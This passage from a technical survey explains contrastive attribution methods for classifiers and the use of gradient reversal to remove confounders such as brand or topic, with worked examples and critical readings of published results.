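A user without a particular alternative in mind can compare the class with all its rivals at once. Wang and Wang subtract the other classes' attributions in proportion to their probabilities:

$$\phi^t_{\text{weighted}} = \phi^t - \sum_{s \neq t} \alpha_s \phi^s .$$

Here $\phi^t$ is a token's attribution for the logit of class $t$, and $\alpha_s$ is the relative probability of class $s$ among the rivals, as in the previous section. Because the weights $\alpha_s$ add up to one, the result is the weighted average of the one-foil contrasts. In the running example, the question class has a weight of 0.73 and the praise class 0.27, so "refund" scores 0.73 × 1.0 + 0.27 × 2.5 = 1.40 and "thanks" scores −0.63. These equal the log-odds scores from the previous section.

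The weights given to the other classes affect the result. Eriksson and colleagues repeated a comparison with two simpler schemes: subtracting the plain average of all the other classes, and subtracting only the strongest competing class. The plain average gave almost the same heatmaps as no subtraction, because each of the other classes received a tiny weight. Subtracting only the strongest one worked much like the weighted version, in that small changes to the image along either gradient raised the probability and accuracy.

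In their reproduction, Eriksson and colleagues also confirmed that the weighted contrast is better at finding evidence for a class. For the bird photographs described earlier, they kept only the regions that supported the second most likely species and blurred the rest. That species' average share of the top two species' combined probability rose from 0.29 to 0.46 with ordinary Grad-CAM and to 0.76 with the weighted contrast. The result also held for XGradCAM, a variant that Wang and Wang had not tested.

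Eriksson and colleagues could not reproduce the appearance of the original paper's heatmaps, and theirs showed much larger negative areas. The contrast also made little difference when the second most likely species had a probability below 0.1. In those cases, keeping the supporting regions gave the top species an average share of 0.98 with either method. They suggest that the evidence for many unlikely classes cancels out in the weighted sum. With only three classes, less of the evidence can cancel out, and in the running example "refund" keeps its score of 1.40 even when "broken" makes complaint almost certain.

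All these experiments used images. When Eriksson and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to an image transformer, most heatmaps made no sense, with or without the contrast. They attribute this mainly to attention, which mixes information between positions, so a late activation may not describe the image patch at its own position. Text transformers mix information between tokens in the same way, which is a reason to compute contrastive gradients at the input embeddings rather than in a late layer.

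### Projecting the hidden representation

Jacovi and colleagues remove shared evidence from the classifier's last hidden representation $h$ instead of from the token scores. The final layer computes each logit as the dot product of $h$ with a weight vector, $z_t = w_t \cdot h$. The difference between two logits therefore depends on a single direction, $u = w_t - w_s$, which is also the contrastive gradient at $h$. Projecting $h$ onto this direction gives

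$$C(h) = \frac{u u^\top}{u^\top u}\, h .$$

The projection removes every component of $h$ that supports both classes equally. It can change each of the two logits, but it preserves their difference because $u \cdot C(h) = u \cdot h$.

To measure how much a word or concept matters, Jacovi and colleagues remove it, apply the projection and compute

$$\delta = \frac{p_t}{p_t + p_s} - \frac{q_t}{q_t + q_s} ,$$

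where $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities before and after. This is the change in share they used for the biographies. They also studied sentence pairs in which all the content words of the second sentence appear in the first. For predictions of entailment, removing the trace of this overlap from the representation gave $\delta = 0.433$ against neutral and only 0.006 against contradiction. The classifier used the overlap to rule out neutral, but hardly at all to rule out contradiction.

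These experiments are directly relevant to text classifiers, but the projection does not affect $\delta$. Each share depends only on the difference between the two logits, which the projection leaves unchanged. The measure is already contrastive because it compares two probabilities. The projection is useful when an analyst wants a version of $h$ that contains only the evidence separating the two classes.

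### Removing what confused classes have in common

Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, also use a projection, but they apply it to the gradient and remove a direction instead of keeping one. They first look up the $k$ classes with which the classifier most often confuses the target class on held-out data, and average the gradients of these classes' logits to get $\bar\gamma$. They then subtract the part of the target's gradient $\gamma_t$ that is aligned with this average:

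$$\gamma_t^{\perp} = \gamma_t - \frac{\langle \gamma_t, \bar\gamma \rangle}{\lVert \bar\gamma \rVert^2 + \epsilon}\, \bar\gamma .$$

The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The heatmap is the remaining gradient multiplied by the network's activations, with negative values then set to zero.

CASE removes the aligned part of the gradient, which is not the same as subtracting the average gradient. In the running example, with word counts in place of image activations and both other classes as the confused ones, the formula subtracts only 0.78 times the average. Before negative values are set to zero, "refund" scores 1.70, "thanks" −0.59 and "order" 0.43, even though "order" contributes equally to all three classes. Because the factor is not exactly one, a function added to every logit can still change CASE's attributions, whereas it cancels in logit differences.

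Williamson and colleagues tested CASE only on images, with four convolutional networks. CASE made explanations more specific to a class, but not clearly more faithful. They measured how much the most important 5% of pixels overlapped between the explanations for the two most likely classes. The median overlap was significantly below 50% on all four networks for CASE, but on only one for Grad-CAM. Low overlap alone is weak evidence of quality, since two random heatmaps would share only about 5% of these pixels. Removing the highlighted pixels reduced the classifier's confidence about as much for CASE as for Grad-CAM, by 0.141 and 0.136 on ResNet and by 0.132 and 0.133 on VGG. LayerCAM and ScoreCAM did significantly better than CASE on VGG. Grad-CAM++ is also described as better there in the paper's text, but it is listed with a smaller drop of 0.102 in the table.

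### Shared evidence that the classifier needs

The main risk of a projection is that it deletes evidence that two classes share but the classifier uses. Deleting "order" is harmless because the word supports every class equally. But suppose the message is "Refund my missing order, thanks", and "missing" adds 3.0 to both complaint and question but nothing to praise. The word lowers the probability of praise from 12% to 0.7%, yet its score for complaint against question is 0.

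With a one-foil attribution, the user can discover the omission by choosing praise as the foil, which gives "missing" a score of 3.0. The weighted contrast offers little protection against the omission. It gives "missing" a score of only 0.05, because praise is now so unlikely that it has almost no weight. A projection removes the evidence from the representation itself. If $h$ is the word counts of this message, projecting it onto the direction between complaint and question raises the probability of praise from 0.7% to 16%, although the odds of complaint over question stay the same.

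Jacovi and colleagues measured this effect for biographies by applying the projection alone and comparing the predicted probabilities before and after. They used a symmetrized Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the probabilities do not change. For paralegal predictions, the divergence was 4.68 with attorney as the foil and 0.78 with surgeon. The features that separate a paralegal from an attorney are of little use for identifying the other 25 professions, so keeping only those features changes the predictions a lot. The projection therefore distorts predictions most when the classes are similar, even though similar classes are otherwise the most informative foils.

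A related risk is that CASE removes evidence the network needs. In an example from Williamson and colleagues, it removes marine features that a tiger shark shares with a great white shark, but the network may use exactly those features to distinguish both sharks from land animals. They checked whether the projection removes nearly all of the gradient, and found no such case among 4,774 heatmaps. However, even their most lenient threshold counted only cases where less than a ten-thousandth of the gradient's length remained, so the check does not rule out large losses.

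### Contrasting activations in text classifiers

Han, Lee and Lee (2025), in *Contrast-CAT*, developed a method specifically for transformer text classifiers. They compare the explained text with other texts, not its class with other classes. For each token $i$ and layer $\ell$, they subtract a reference text's activation $R_i^\ell$ from the explained text's activation $A_i^\ell$. They multiply the difference by the gradient of the class score $f_c$ and by $\hat\alpha_i^\ell$, the average attention to the token, and add up the results over all layers:

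$$I_R(x)_i = \sum_\ell \hat\alpha_i^\ell \; \frac{\partial f_c(x)}{\partial A_i^\ell} \cdot \big(A_i^\ell - R_i^\ell\big) .$$

A reference must be a training text with a score below 0.001 for the explained class. For the negative review "It is very slow", one reference was "It is a whole lot of fun". Han and colleagues use 30 references per class and compute one attribution from each. They delete the highest-scoring tokens of each attribution one at a time and record how far the probability of the class falls. They average only the attributions whose average drop is at least one standard deviation above the mean.

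The formula resembles gradient × input with a real text as the baseline, but it does not reliably remove evidence that classes share. Suppose $f_c$ is the complaint logit of the running example, with word counts as the only layer and no attention weights. The score for "order" would fall from 2.0 to 0 if the reference were a praise message that also contained the word, but would stay at 2.0 if the praise message did not contain it. In a transformer, the result also depends on position, because the formula compares each token with whatever is at the same position in the reference.

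Han and colleagues tested the method mainly with BERT on four sentiment datasets, which were Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews, SST2 film-review sentences, and IMDB. They used 2,000 test texts per dataset, or the whole test set for SST2. They compared the method with 11 others based on attention, relevance propagation (which passes a prediction's score backwards through the layers), or activations. Their main measure, AOPC, is the average drop in the predicted class's probability when the highest-scoring 10% to 90% of tokens are removed, so higher is better.

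| Dataset | Contrast-CAT | Random references | Same-class references | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 0.703 | 0.513 | 0.144 | 0.560 (TIS) |
| Yelp | 0.687 | 0.496 | 0.159 | 0.494 (TIS) |
| SST2 | 0.654 | 0.433 | 0.089 | 0.463 (TIS) |
| IMDB | 0.738 | 0.634 | 0.124 | 0.644 (AttCAT) |

TIS masks groups of tokens and measures the effect on the output, while AttCAT multiplies activations by gradients and attention without subtracting a reference. The low scores with same-class references make sense, because subtracting them removes the evidence that the explanation should show.

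The method also had the highest AOPC on AG News, a dataset of news topics, with 0.434 against 0.354 for TIS. With Llama-2, a larger language model, the method scored between 0.554 and 0.727 on the four sentiment datasets, while the best competing scores were between 0.339 and 0.395. The method also did better on a second measure, which compares the log probabilities before and after removal. The printed formula for this measure should give negative values when the probability falls, but all the reported values are positive, which makes them hard to interpret.

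Most of the advantage in AOPC comes from the deletion filter. Averaged over the four sentiment datasets with BERT, the full method scores 0.696. Without the filter it scores 0.556, only slightly more than TIS at 0.534 and AttCAT at 0.526. The filter selects the attributions whose top tokens, when deleted, reduce the class probability most, which is almost exactly what AOPC measures. The large gain is therefore not independent evidence that subtracting activations removes irrelevant signals, though the filter may well find better explanations. A fairer test would apply the same filter to the competing methods.

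A more independent check removes the lowest-scoring tokens first, which should hardly affect the prediction. With BERT, the probability fell least under the full method on all four datasets, for example by 0.147 on SST2 compared with 0.205 for AttCAT. The full method did not always do best with other models. On Amazon reviews with Llama-2, the probability fell by 0.233 under the full method and by 0.217 under raw attention. The comparison also omits Integrated Gradients and the simple subtraction of two logits from the start of this section, so it does not show whether the full method's extra steps improve on that subtraction.

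### Negating a gradient after training

Grad-CAM also has a counterfactual version, which reverses the sign of the class gradient. In a set of tutorial slides, AlRegib and Prabhushankar (2023) illustrate it with the question of what would happen if the bull mastiff were not in the image, and state that the negation "effectively removes these regions from analysis". This is true of the heatmap but not of the classifier. If $A^k$ is a feature map and $w_k$ is the average class gradient over it, the ordinary and the counterfactual heatmaps are

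$$M = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k A^k\Big), \qquad M' = \text{ReLU}\Big(-\sum_k w_k A^k\Big) .$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero, so the first heatmap shows regions that support the class and the second shows regions that count against it. Both come from the same signed sum, and the negation only changes whether the heatmap shows its positive or negative values. To find out what the classifier would do without the dog, the analyst has to mask the dog and run the classifier again.

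The same holds for text. Negating the scores for complaint against question turns 0, 1.0 and −0.5 into 0, −1.0 and 0.5. After ReLU, only "thanks" remains, which is evidence against complaint in this comparison. The negated scores are also the attribution for question against complaint, so negation only swaps the explained class and the foil. The classifier still uses "refund" as before because its parameters have not changed. Reversing a gradient can remove information from the classifier only during training, when the reversed gradient updates the encoder's parameters.

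## Removing a known confounder by flipping gradients during training

Gradient reversal, also called gradient flipping, discourages the encoder from representing a confounder, such as the brand in an advertisement. It requires every training text to be labeled with the confounder's value, because a second prediction head has to learn to predict that value.

Gradient flipping changes the classifier and leaves the text alone. It is unrelated to token flipping, as in HotFlip, an attack that edits the input to a trained text classifier without changing the classifier itself. HotFlip uses gradients to find a character or word whose replacement would change the classifier's prediction.

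### The gradient reversal layer

*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (Ganin and Lempitsky, 2014) introduced the method to help a classifier trained on labelled data of one kind, such as synthetic images, work on unlabelled data of another kind, such as real photographs. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) extended it to text, where an analyst may have labelled film reviews but want to classify book reviews. The network has two heads on one encoder, like the advertising network described earlier, but the second head predicts which kind of data the input is. For attribution, the second head predicts the confounder instead.

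The reversal layer sits between the encoder and the confounder head. On the forward pass, it hands on the encoder's representation $h$ unchanged. On the backward pass, it multiplies the gradient by $-\lambda$, where the positive number $\lambda$ is the flipping strength:

$$R_\lambda(h) = h, \qquad \frac{dR_\lambda}{dh} = -\lambda I .$$

No real function satisfies both equations, since the true derivative of $h$ with respect to itself is the identity matrix $I$. The layer is a rule for training, and it has no parameters of its own. With $L_Y$ for the outcome loss, $L_C$ for the confounder loss and $\mu$ for the learning rate, each training step makes three updates:

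$$\theta_{\text{enc}} \leftarrow \theta_{\text{enc}} - \mu\left(\frac{\partial L_Y}{\partial \theta_{\text{enc}}} - \lambda \frac{\partial L_C}{\partial \theta_{\text{enc}}}\right)$$

$$\theta_Y \leftarrow \theta_Y - \mu \frac{\partial L_Y}{\partial \theta_Y}, \qquad \theta_C \leftarrow \theta_C - \mu \frac{\partial L_C}{\partial \theta_C} .$$

Each head minimizes its own loss as usual. Only the encoder, with parameters $\theta_{\text{enc}}$, receives the flipped gradient from the confounder head, so it minimizes $L_Y - \lambda L_C$. This trains it to keep information that helps predict the outcome and remove information that helps predict the confounder.

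The method works only if the confounder head learns to predict the brand as accurately as it can. Training the whole network on $L_Y - \lambda L_C$ without a gradient reversal layer would instead train the head to increase its own loss, which it could do by predicting the wrong brand for every text. The total loss would then be very low even if the encoder kept all its information about the brand.

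The gradient reversal layer can also mislead an analyst after training. If the analyst computes attributions for the confounder head to see which words still reveal the brand, the layer multiplies every gradient by $-\lambda$, so words that indicate the brand appear to count against it. Removing the layer first prevents this. Attributions for the outcome are unaffected because gradients of the outcome head's logits do not pass through the layer.

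Ganin and colleagues justify the method with a mathematical bound. A classifier's error on the new kind of data is at most the sum of its error on the old kind, a measure of how well another classifier can tell the two kinds apart, and terms for the sample size and for the combined error of the best single classifier on both. Making the two kinds indistinguishable shrinks the second term. The bound concerns only accuracy on new data, so whether flipping gradients gives better word scores is a separate question.

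### One update in numbers

Consider a network for advertisements whose encoder computes a single number, the sum of one weight per word or phrase in the text. The outcome head uses this number to predict whether the advertisement gets many clicks, and the brand head uses it to predict whether Acme placed the advertisement. At some point in training, the gradients at two of the encoder's weights are:

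| Weight | Gradient of $L_Y$ | Gradient of $L_C$ |
|---|---|---|
| "Acme" | −0.30 | −0.80 |
| "free shipping" | −0.40 | −0.05 |

All four gradients are negative, so raising either weight would lower both losses. "Acme" mostly helps predict the brand, while "free shipping" mostly helps predict clicks. With a learning rate of 0.1, one update changes the weights as follows:

| Training rule | Change for "Acme" | Change for "free shipping" |
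|---|---|---|
| Outcome loss only | +0.030 | +0.040 |
| Sum of both losses | +0.110 | +0.045 |
| Flipping, λ = 0.2 | +0.014 | +0.039 |
| Flipping, λ = 0.375 | 0 | +0.038 |
| Flipping, λ = 1 | −0.050 | +0.035 |
| Flipping, λ = 3 | −0.210 | +0.025 |

Adding a brand head without flipping its gradient makes the problem worse, because the weight of "Acme" rises by 0.110, compared with 0.030 with no brand head. With flipping and λ = 1, the change is −0.1 × (−0.30 + 0.80) = −0.050, so the weight falls. "Free shipping" loses little, because the brand head hardly uses it.

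A weak flip slows the rise in the brand word's weight but doesn't stop it. At λ = 0.2, the weight still rises by 0.014. It stops rising when λ equals the ratio of the word's two gradients, 0.30 / 0.80 = 0.375. For "free shipping" the ratio is 0.40 / 0.05 = 8, so any λ between 0.375 and 8 lowers the brand word's weight and raises the weight of "free shipping". This range holds for one update only, since the gradients change as the heads learn.

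Lowering a weight can push it past zero and leave it larger in magnitude. If the weight of "Acme" was 0.02 before the update, it becomes −0.03 with λ = 1 and −0.19 with λ = 3. In both cases, the brand name now lowers the encoder's number by more than it used to raise it. The brand head can learn that a low number means Acme, so the weight carries more information about the brand than before. If the outcome head has a positive weight, the attribution for "Acme" also turns negative, and a user would conclude that the brand name puts customers off.

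Training can correct this if the brand head learns quickly enough. Once the head has learned to associate Acme with a low number, raising the weight towards zero makes the head's task harder, so the gradient of $L_C$ becomes positive and the flipped gradient pushes the weight back up. If the head learns too slowly or λ is too large, the weight can overshoot in one direction and then the other.

Flipping can also give weight to words unrelated to the outcome. Suppose "boots" is common in other brands' advertisements but rare in Acme's, and does not affect clicks. Its gradients might be 0 for $L_Y$ and +0.20 for $L_C$, because a higher weight would make the other brands' advertisements look more like Acme's. With λ = 1, the weight of "boots" rises by 0.02. This makes the brand harder to detect, but "boots" would appear in the attribution as evidence for clicks.

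### When the confounder and the outcome overlap

Words that describe the outcome are often related to the confounder too. If Acme's kettles really did leak, "leaking" is a sign of both a complaint and Acme. With gradients of −0.40 for the outcome loss and −0.50 for the brand loss, one update with λ = 1 would lower the word's weight by 0.01, even though it is the kind of word the user wants to see.

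Removing the brand completely can reduce accuracy for the same reason. Suppose half of all messages are about Acme, and 90% of these are complaints, compared with 10% of the others. A classifier whose representation contains no trace of the brand must predict complaint equally often for both groups. If it does so for half the messages in each group, it is wrong on at least 40% of the Acme messages and at least 40% of the others. No other rate does better, so its accuracy cannot exceed 60%, even if the wording perfectly separates complaints from other messages.

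The conflict disappears if each brand has the same share of complaints. Balancing the data this way before training therefore leaves less for flipping to remove and makes flipping less likely to damage the evidence the user wants.

### Product descriptions on Rakuten

Pryzant, Chung and Jurafsky (2017), in *Predicting Sales from the Language of Product Descriptions*, brought gradient flipping to the study of which words help sell a product, whatever its brand and price. Their data were 93,591 descriptions of chocolate and health products on Rakuten, a Japanese online marketplace. They call the technique gradient reversal but label the networks with and without it "+GF" and "-GF".

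An LSTM turns each description into a sequence of hidden states, and an attention layer averages them into one vector. Three heads use this vector to predict the logarithm of sales, the brand and whether the price is high or low. The reversal layers multiply the gradients from the brand and price heads by −λ, with λ = 1.

Pryzant and colleagues scored the words using attention weights rather than gradients. They standardized the weights for each description by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. If a word occurred more than once in the data, they kept its highest score. The 500 words or word pieces with the highest scores formed the lexicon.

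They tested a lexicon by fitting a regression that predicted sales from the lexicon's words, the product and the brand. The test set was 2,131 listings, which they had matched to products by hand to get several vendors' descriptions of the same product. Product and brand alone explained 57% of the variance in sales for chocolate and 44% for health products. The table shows the variance explained when the regression also included the text.

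| Lexicon from | Chocolate, word pieces | Chocolate, words | Health, word pieces | Health, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network with flipping | 81% | 81% | 78% | 75% |
| Network without flipping | 76% | 75% | 64% | 69% |

Flipping improved the lexicon in all four comparisons. Without flipping, one of the highest-scoring words was the Japanese word for "free", which reflects a pricing strategy. With flipping, that word was missing from the lexicon. Price was a confounder in the Rakuten study, so "free shipping" was an unwanted signal there, although it was a phrase to keep in the two-weight example above, where brand was the only confounder.

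The evidence that flipping removed the brand is weaker. On a scale from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, the average association between a selected word piece and the brand was 0.42 with flipping, which is still far from zero. Three standard methods of selecting words, none of which used a neural network, scored between 0.54 and 0.58. The comparison does not include the network trained without flipping, so some of the improvement may come from the network itself.

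Pryzant and colleagues state that only their method avoided words related to product, brand or price. Seven of its ten highest-scoring words for chocolate are place names, such as Kobe, France and Hawaii. When another method selected a place name that occurs in a vendor's address, they counted it as related to the confounder. Some of the place names in their own list may also point to particular vendors or products, so their claim is open to some doubt.

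### The Adversarial Selector

Pryzant, Shen and colleagues (2018) generalized this approach in *Deconfounded Lexicon Induction for Interpretable Social Science*, with a method called the Adversarial Selector. It accepts any number of outcomes and confounders, each with its own head, and reverses the gradients from the confounder heads with λ = 1. They tested two encoders. The first is an LSTM with attention, which selects the words with the highest average attention over a test set for the lexicon. The second is a small feed-forward network that compresses a list of word frequencies, and it scores each word by the sum of the absolute values of its first-layer weights.

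They applied the method to three kinds of text:

| Texts | Outcome | Confounders |
|---|---|---|
| 189,486 complaints to a US consumer protection agency | Response within 15 days | Type of issue, financial product |
| 141,753 course listings at Stanford University | Enrolment | Subject, level, timetable and other course details |
| 59,487 health products on Rakuten | Sales | Price, seller |

Over 500 random splits of the data, they measured how much each method's 150-word lexicon improved predictions that already used the confounders. The attention version of the Adversarial Selector did best on the course descriptions. On the complaints, a method that uses residualization instead of gradient flipping had the best ratio of predictive improvement to association with the confounders.

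The word lists differ as expected. For the courses, an ordinary regression picked "programming", "computer", "chemical" and "prerequisites", which mostly indicate the subject or level. The Adversarial Selector picked "future", "eating", "guest", "sexual" and "project", which Pryzant and colleagues interpret as topics and features that attract students.

Attention weights and absolute values have no sign, so "eating" could just as well predict low enrolment. Pryzant and colleagues acknowledge in their later work on advertisements that the Adversarial Selector can find words that matter but not which outcome they favour.

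Another limitation is that flipping can remove only a confounder that has a head, or whatever happens to vary with that confounder. The ten highest-scoring words in the Rakuten lexicon include polite forms of speech, which a seller could use for any product, but also "protein", "soy" and "tablet", which describe the product. The dataset did not record product types. Pryzant and colleagues suggest that controlling for the seller may help, since sellers tend to specialize. However, if one seller offered both soy protein and plasters, controlling for the seller would not remove the difference between those products.

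### Projecting output weights onto n-grams

The Convolutional Adversarial Selector, which Pryzant and colleagues developed for advertisements, replaces attention with signed scores for each class. Its encoder slides filters along the text. At each position, a filter covers $n$ neighbouring words, called an n-gram, and outputs a number for how strongly they match its learned pattern. The numbers from one filter form a feature map.

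Let $F_{i,j}$ be the activation of filter $i$ at the n-gram in position $j$. The encoder adds up each feature map to get one number per filter, and the outcome head multiplies these numbers by its weights $W_{i,k}$ to get the logit of class $k$:

$$e_i = \sum_j F_{i,j}, \qquad z_k = \sum_i e_i W_{i,k} .$$

A second linear head predicts the brand from the same numbers $e_i$, and a reversal layer with λ = 1 flips its gradient on the way to the encoder. After training, the analyst computes a score for each n-gram from the outcome head alone:

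$$M_k(v_j) = \sum_i F_{i,j}\, W_{i,k} .$$

The formula comes from swapping the order of the two sums in the logit, since

$$z_k = \sum_i \Big(\sum_j F_{i,j}\Big) W_{i,k} = \sum_j M_k(v_j) .$$

The n-gram scores therefore add up to exactly the logit. If the encoder averages each map instead of summing it, the analyst also has to divide the scores by the number of positions.

For example, a classifier could apply two filters to pairs of words in the text "Acme shoes free shipping". The outcome head's weights for these filters are 0.8 and −0.1 for the high-click class.

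| Pair | Filter 1 | Filter 2 | Score for high clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Acme shoes" | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.06 |
| "shoes free" | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| "free shipping" | 1.5 | 0.1 | 1.19 |
| Total | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.30 |

Filter 2 responds strongly to the brand, but the outcome head hardly uses that filter, so "Acme shoes" gets a small score. The logit is 1.8 × 0.8 − 1.4 × 0.1 = 1.30, the same as the sum of the scores. The brand can therefore remain in the representation even when its attribution is close to zero.

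Pryzant and colleagues build a lexicon by averaging each n-gram's scores over a dataset and selecting the n-grams with the highest averages for each class. In a real-estate advertisement, flipping the gradients shifted the scores away from brand-related words.

The method needs a single linear layer between $e$ and the logits. Suppose the head instead has a hidden unit that computes ReLU$(e_1 - 1)$, and that two n-grams each add 1 to $e_1$. Together they produce an output of 1, but either one alone produces 0. The output weights don't determine how to divide the 1 between them. Deleting either n-gram removes the whole output, so adding the effects of the two deletions would count it twice. An analyst can still apply Integrated Gradients to the logit of such a head, but the scores will then depend on a path and a baseline.

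The convolutional encoder also helps with attribution because an activation at position $j$ depends only on the $n$ words at that position, so its score cannot include information from the rest of the text. In contrast, an LSTM's hidden state at "shipping" may contain information about an "Acme" several words earlier. However, the convolutional network cannot learn patterns longer than its widest filter, except by adding up evidence from separate n-grams.

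### Topics as confounders in native-language identification

*Topics to Avoid* (Kumar et al., 2019) tested gradient flipping on a task with an obvious confounder, identifying an author's native language from a text in English. Swedes write about Sweden more often than other people do, so a classifier can do well by recognizing place names without learning anything about how Swedish speakers write English.

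They used two datasets. The first contained Reddit posts by speakers of ten languages, with about 260,000 for training. All the training posts came from forums about Europe, so posts from other forums tested the classifier on unfamiliar topics. The second contained essays by speakers of eleven languages, written in response to eight prompts. They left one prompt at a time out of training and tested the classifier on the essays about it.

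An ordinary classifier correctly identified 52.5% of the authors on the European forums but only 25.7% on the others. Hiding the 20 words most strongly associated with each language reduced accuracy on the European forums to 32.8%. Nearly all of these words were names of places, nationalities or politicians.

The researchers had no topic labels, so they constructed the confounder from the text. They computed how strongly each word was associated with each language, then combined these values to get the probability of each language given a text's words. They trained the confounder head to predict these probabilities. As a baseline, they flipped its gradient with λ = 0.2. The table shows the percentage of authors that each classifier identified correctly.

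| Training method | Essays, same prompts | Essays, new prompt | Reddit, European forums | Reddit, other forums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.0 | 58.3 | 52.5 | 25.7 |
| Gradient flipping | 12.7 | 13.6 | 22.5 | 15.7 |
| Alternating training | 61.9 | 60.4 | 48.8 | 22.9 |

Flipping gradients reduced the essay classifier's accuracy to close to chance, which is about 9% for eleven languages. Kumar and colleagues report that the method was unstable and sensitive to its settings. They add that it has worked for confounders with distinct categories, such as binary gender, but not for continuous ones like their topic probabilities.

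The choice of confounder probably contributed to the failure. The "topics" are a simple guess at the author's native language, based on the words in the text. Training the encoder to be useless for predicting this guess directly conflicts with training it to predict the native language. A brand or a price overlaps with its outcome much less, so these results are weak evidence of how well gradient flipping would work on product descriptions.

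Their alternative, alternating training, trains the encoder and the confounder head in turns to remove the topics. They first train the encoder and the outcome head as usual. They then freeze the encoder and train a new confounder head to predict the topics. Next, they freeze the confounder head and train the encoder so that the outcome head predicts the language and the confounder head gives every topic the same probability. They repeat the last two steps several times. In each round, they train the encoder against a head chosen at random from all the earlier rounds, because a single head could learn to recover the topics each time the encoder represented them differently.

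Training the encoder toward equal probabilities avoids the problem with negative weights. A flipped gradient trains the encoder to make the confounder head as wrong as possible, but if the head is always wrong, its output can be reversed to recover the confounder. Once the probabilities are equal, they contain no information about the confounder, and the loss doesn't push the encoder any further.

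Alternating training raised accuracy on essays about a new prompt from 58.3% to 60.4%, with almost no loss of accuracy on familiar prompts. On Reddit, it did worse than ordinary training on both the European forums and the others. Accuracy on the other forums should have risen if the method had replaced topic with more general evidence about writing style. The classifier did rely less on topic words. Hiding the 20 top words per language lowered its accuracy on the European forums by 10.1 percentage points, compared with 19.7 for the ordinary classifier.

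Alternating training completely changed which words received the most attention. Kumar and colleagues compiled lexicons from the Reddit data by averaging each word's attention. The list for the ordinary classifier consisted entirely of country names, nationalities and the abbreviation "eu", beginning with "sweden", "france" and "greece". After alternating training, it began with "the", "in", "to" and "of". This seems plausible, since articles and prepositions are notoriously difficult for people learning English as a second language.

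They then repeated the analysis with gradients of the predicted language's probability. The list for the retrained classifier also began with "the", "of" and "to", but six of its 18 entries were "greece", "romania", "france", "finland", "french" and "finnish". The attention lexicon had contained none of these words, so anyone who looked only at attention would have believed that the geographical terms were gone.

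### Attention weights as a measure of importance

A disagreement between two attribution methods does not show which one is right. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested attention more directly in trained text classifiers by setting an item's attention weight to zero, rescaling the remaining weights to sum to one, and checking whether the prediction changed. The classifiers sorted questions by topic or predicted review ratings.

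In one set of classifiers, the attention layer assigned weights to whole sentences. Removing the sentence with the highest weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one. Yet in 84% to 90% of the texts, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the predicted class, perhaps partly because several sentences in a text often support the same class.

Serrano and Smith then removed items one at a time, in order of importance, until the prediction changed. A good ranking should require few removals. They compared ranking by attention with ranking by the gradient of the predicted probability with respect to each attention weight. In all 16 classifiers with an encoder before the attention layer, the gradient ranking required fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did. In ten of these classifiers, it required fewer removals for more than half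 of the test texts.

Predictions changed after far fewer removals with a convolutional encoder, which combined each word only with its close neighbours, than with a recurrent one, which spread information over the whole text. Without any encoder, attention usually ranked the items about as well as the gradient, or better. The recurrent encoders in these tests resemble the LSTMs in the Rakuten study, the attention version of the Adversarial Selector and the native-language classifiers. In such a network, the brand may still influence the prediction through the hidden states of other words even if "Acme" has a low attention weight.

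Shared attention also causes a problem specific to flipping, because the reversed gradient from the brand head trains the attention layer along with the rest of the encoder. The gradient can make the brand harder to predict by moving attention away from "Acme", or by keeping attention there and changing the content of the hidden state. In the second case, the lexicon would still contain "Acme" even though the word no longer conveyed the brand. An attention lexicon can therefore wrongly include words as well as wrongly omit them.

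This does not prove that the Rakuten words are wrong, because Serrano and Smith tested the attention layer's items, not the original words. They also do not treat the gradient ranking as a gold standard. But their results are a good reason to compute a flipped classifier's attributions from the outcome head's logit, as the Convolutional Adversarial Selector does, and to use attention at most as a cross-check.

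### Flipping in a transformer

The word lists described so far date from 2017 to 2019 and come from LSTMs, convolutional networks and small feed-forward networks. In *Modular Domain Adaptation*, Chen, Card and Jurafsky (2022) applied gradient reversal to RoBERTa, a transformer, and to logistic regression. They treated the domain of a text, such as the political issue an article is about, as the confounder, and tested the classifiers on domains missing from the training data. The table gives the average accuracy in percent.

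| Task | RoBERTa | RoBERTa with flipping | Always the most common class |
|---|---|---|---|
| How a news article frames an issue | 59.9 | 20.2 | 27.6 |
| When a scientific abstract appeared | 58.4 | 51.2 | 52.6 |
| Score of an Amazon review | 77.2 | 77.7 | 63.1 |
| Sentiment in reviews and tweets | 78.9 | 68.4 | 49.5 |

On the first two tasks, RoBERTa with flipping performed worse than a rule that ignores the text. The frames of news articles are strongly related to the issue, as Chen and colleagues point out, so removing the confounder also removes evidence for the outcome. With logistic regression, the effect of flipping ranged from a loss of 0.9 percentage points to a gain of 3.7.

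These tests measure accuracy on new domains, not the quality of attributions. A classifier could lose accuracy because it no longer uses the confounder, and its word scores could be more useful to a researcher as a result. But if its accuracy is 20.2%, the attributions would explain predictions that are mostly wrong. Before analysing any words, it is sensible to compare the flipped classifier's accuracy with that of always predicting the most common class and that of an ordinary classifier with the same architecture.

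### Why the new weights cannot audit the old classifier

As with any retraining, the attributions of a classifier trained with gradient flipping are weak evidence about the original classifier. Suppose a company wants to know whether its current classifier treats customers of one brand differently. A second classifier, trained with flipping, may give brand names almost no weight even if the current one relies on them for every decision. To audit the current classifier, the company has to compute attributions for that classifier's logits, or replace the brand name in real messages and check whether its predictions change.

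On essays about familiar prompts, the ordinary classifier of Kumar and colleagues reached 62.0% accuracy, and the one with alternating training reached 61.9%. The retrained classifier could therefore do the task about equally well, but this does not show that the ordinary classifier made little use of topics. That classifier lost more accuracy on new prompts, which suggests that it did use them.

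Continuing to train the classifier with flipped gradients does not help either, because the updates change the parameters that the audit is supposed to examine. Comparing the two versions can show which words lost weight, but some of the changes may come from the additional training. Isolating the effect of flipping requires a control that receives the same number of updates without it. Since random initial weights and the order of the training texts also affect the result, each version should be trained several times.

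A researcher who wants to know which phrases help sell chocolate does not have this problem and can choose whichever network best separates wording from brand. The attributions must still describe that network correctly, and the network must have learned a real relation between wording and sales.

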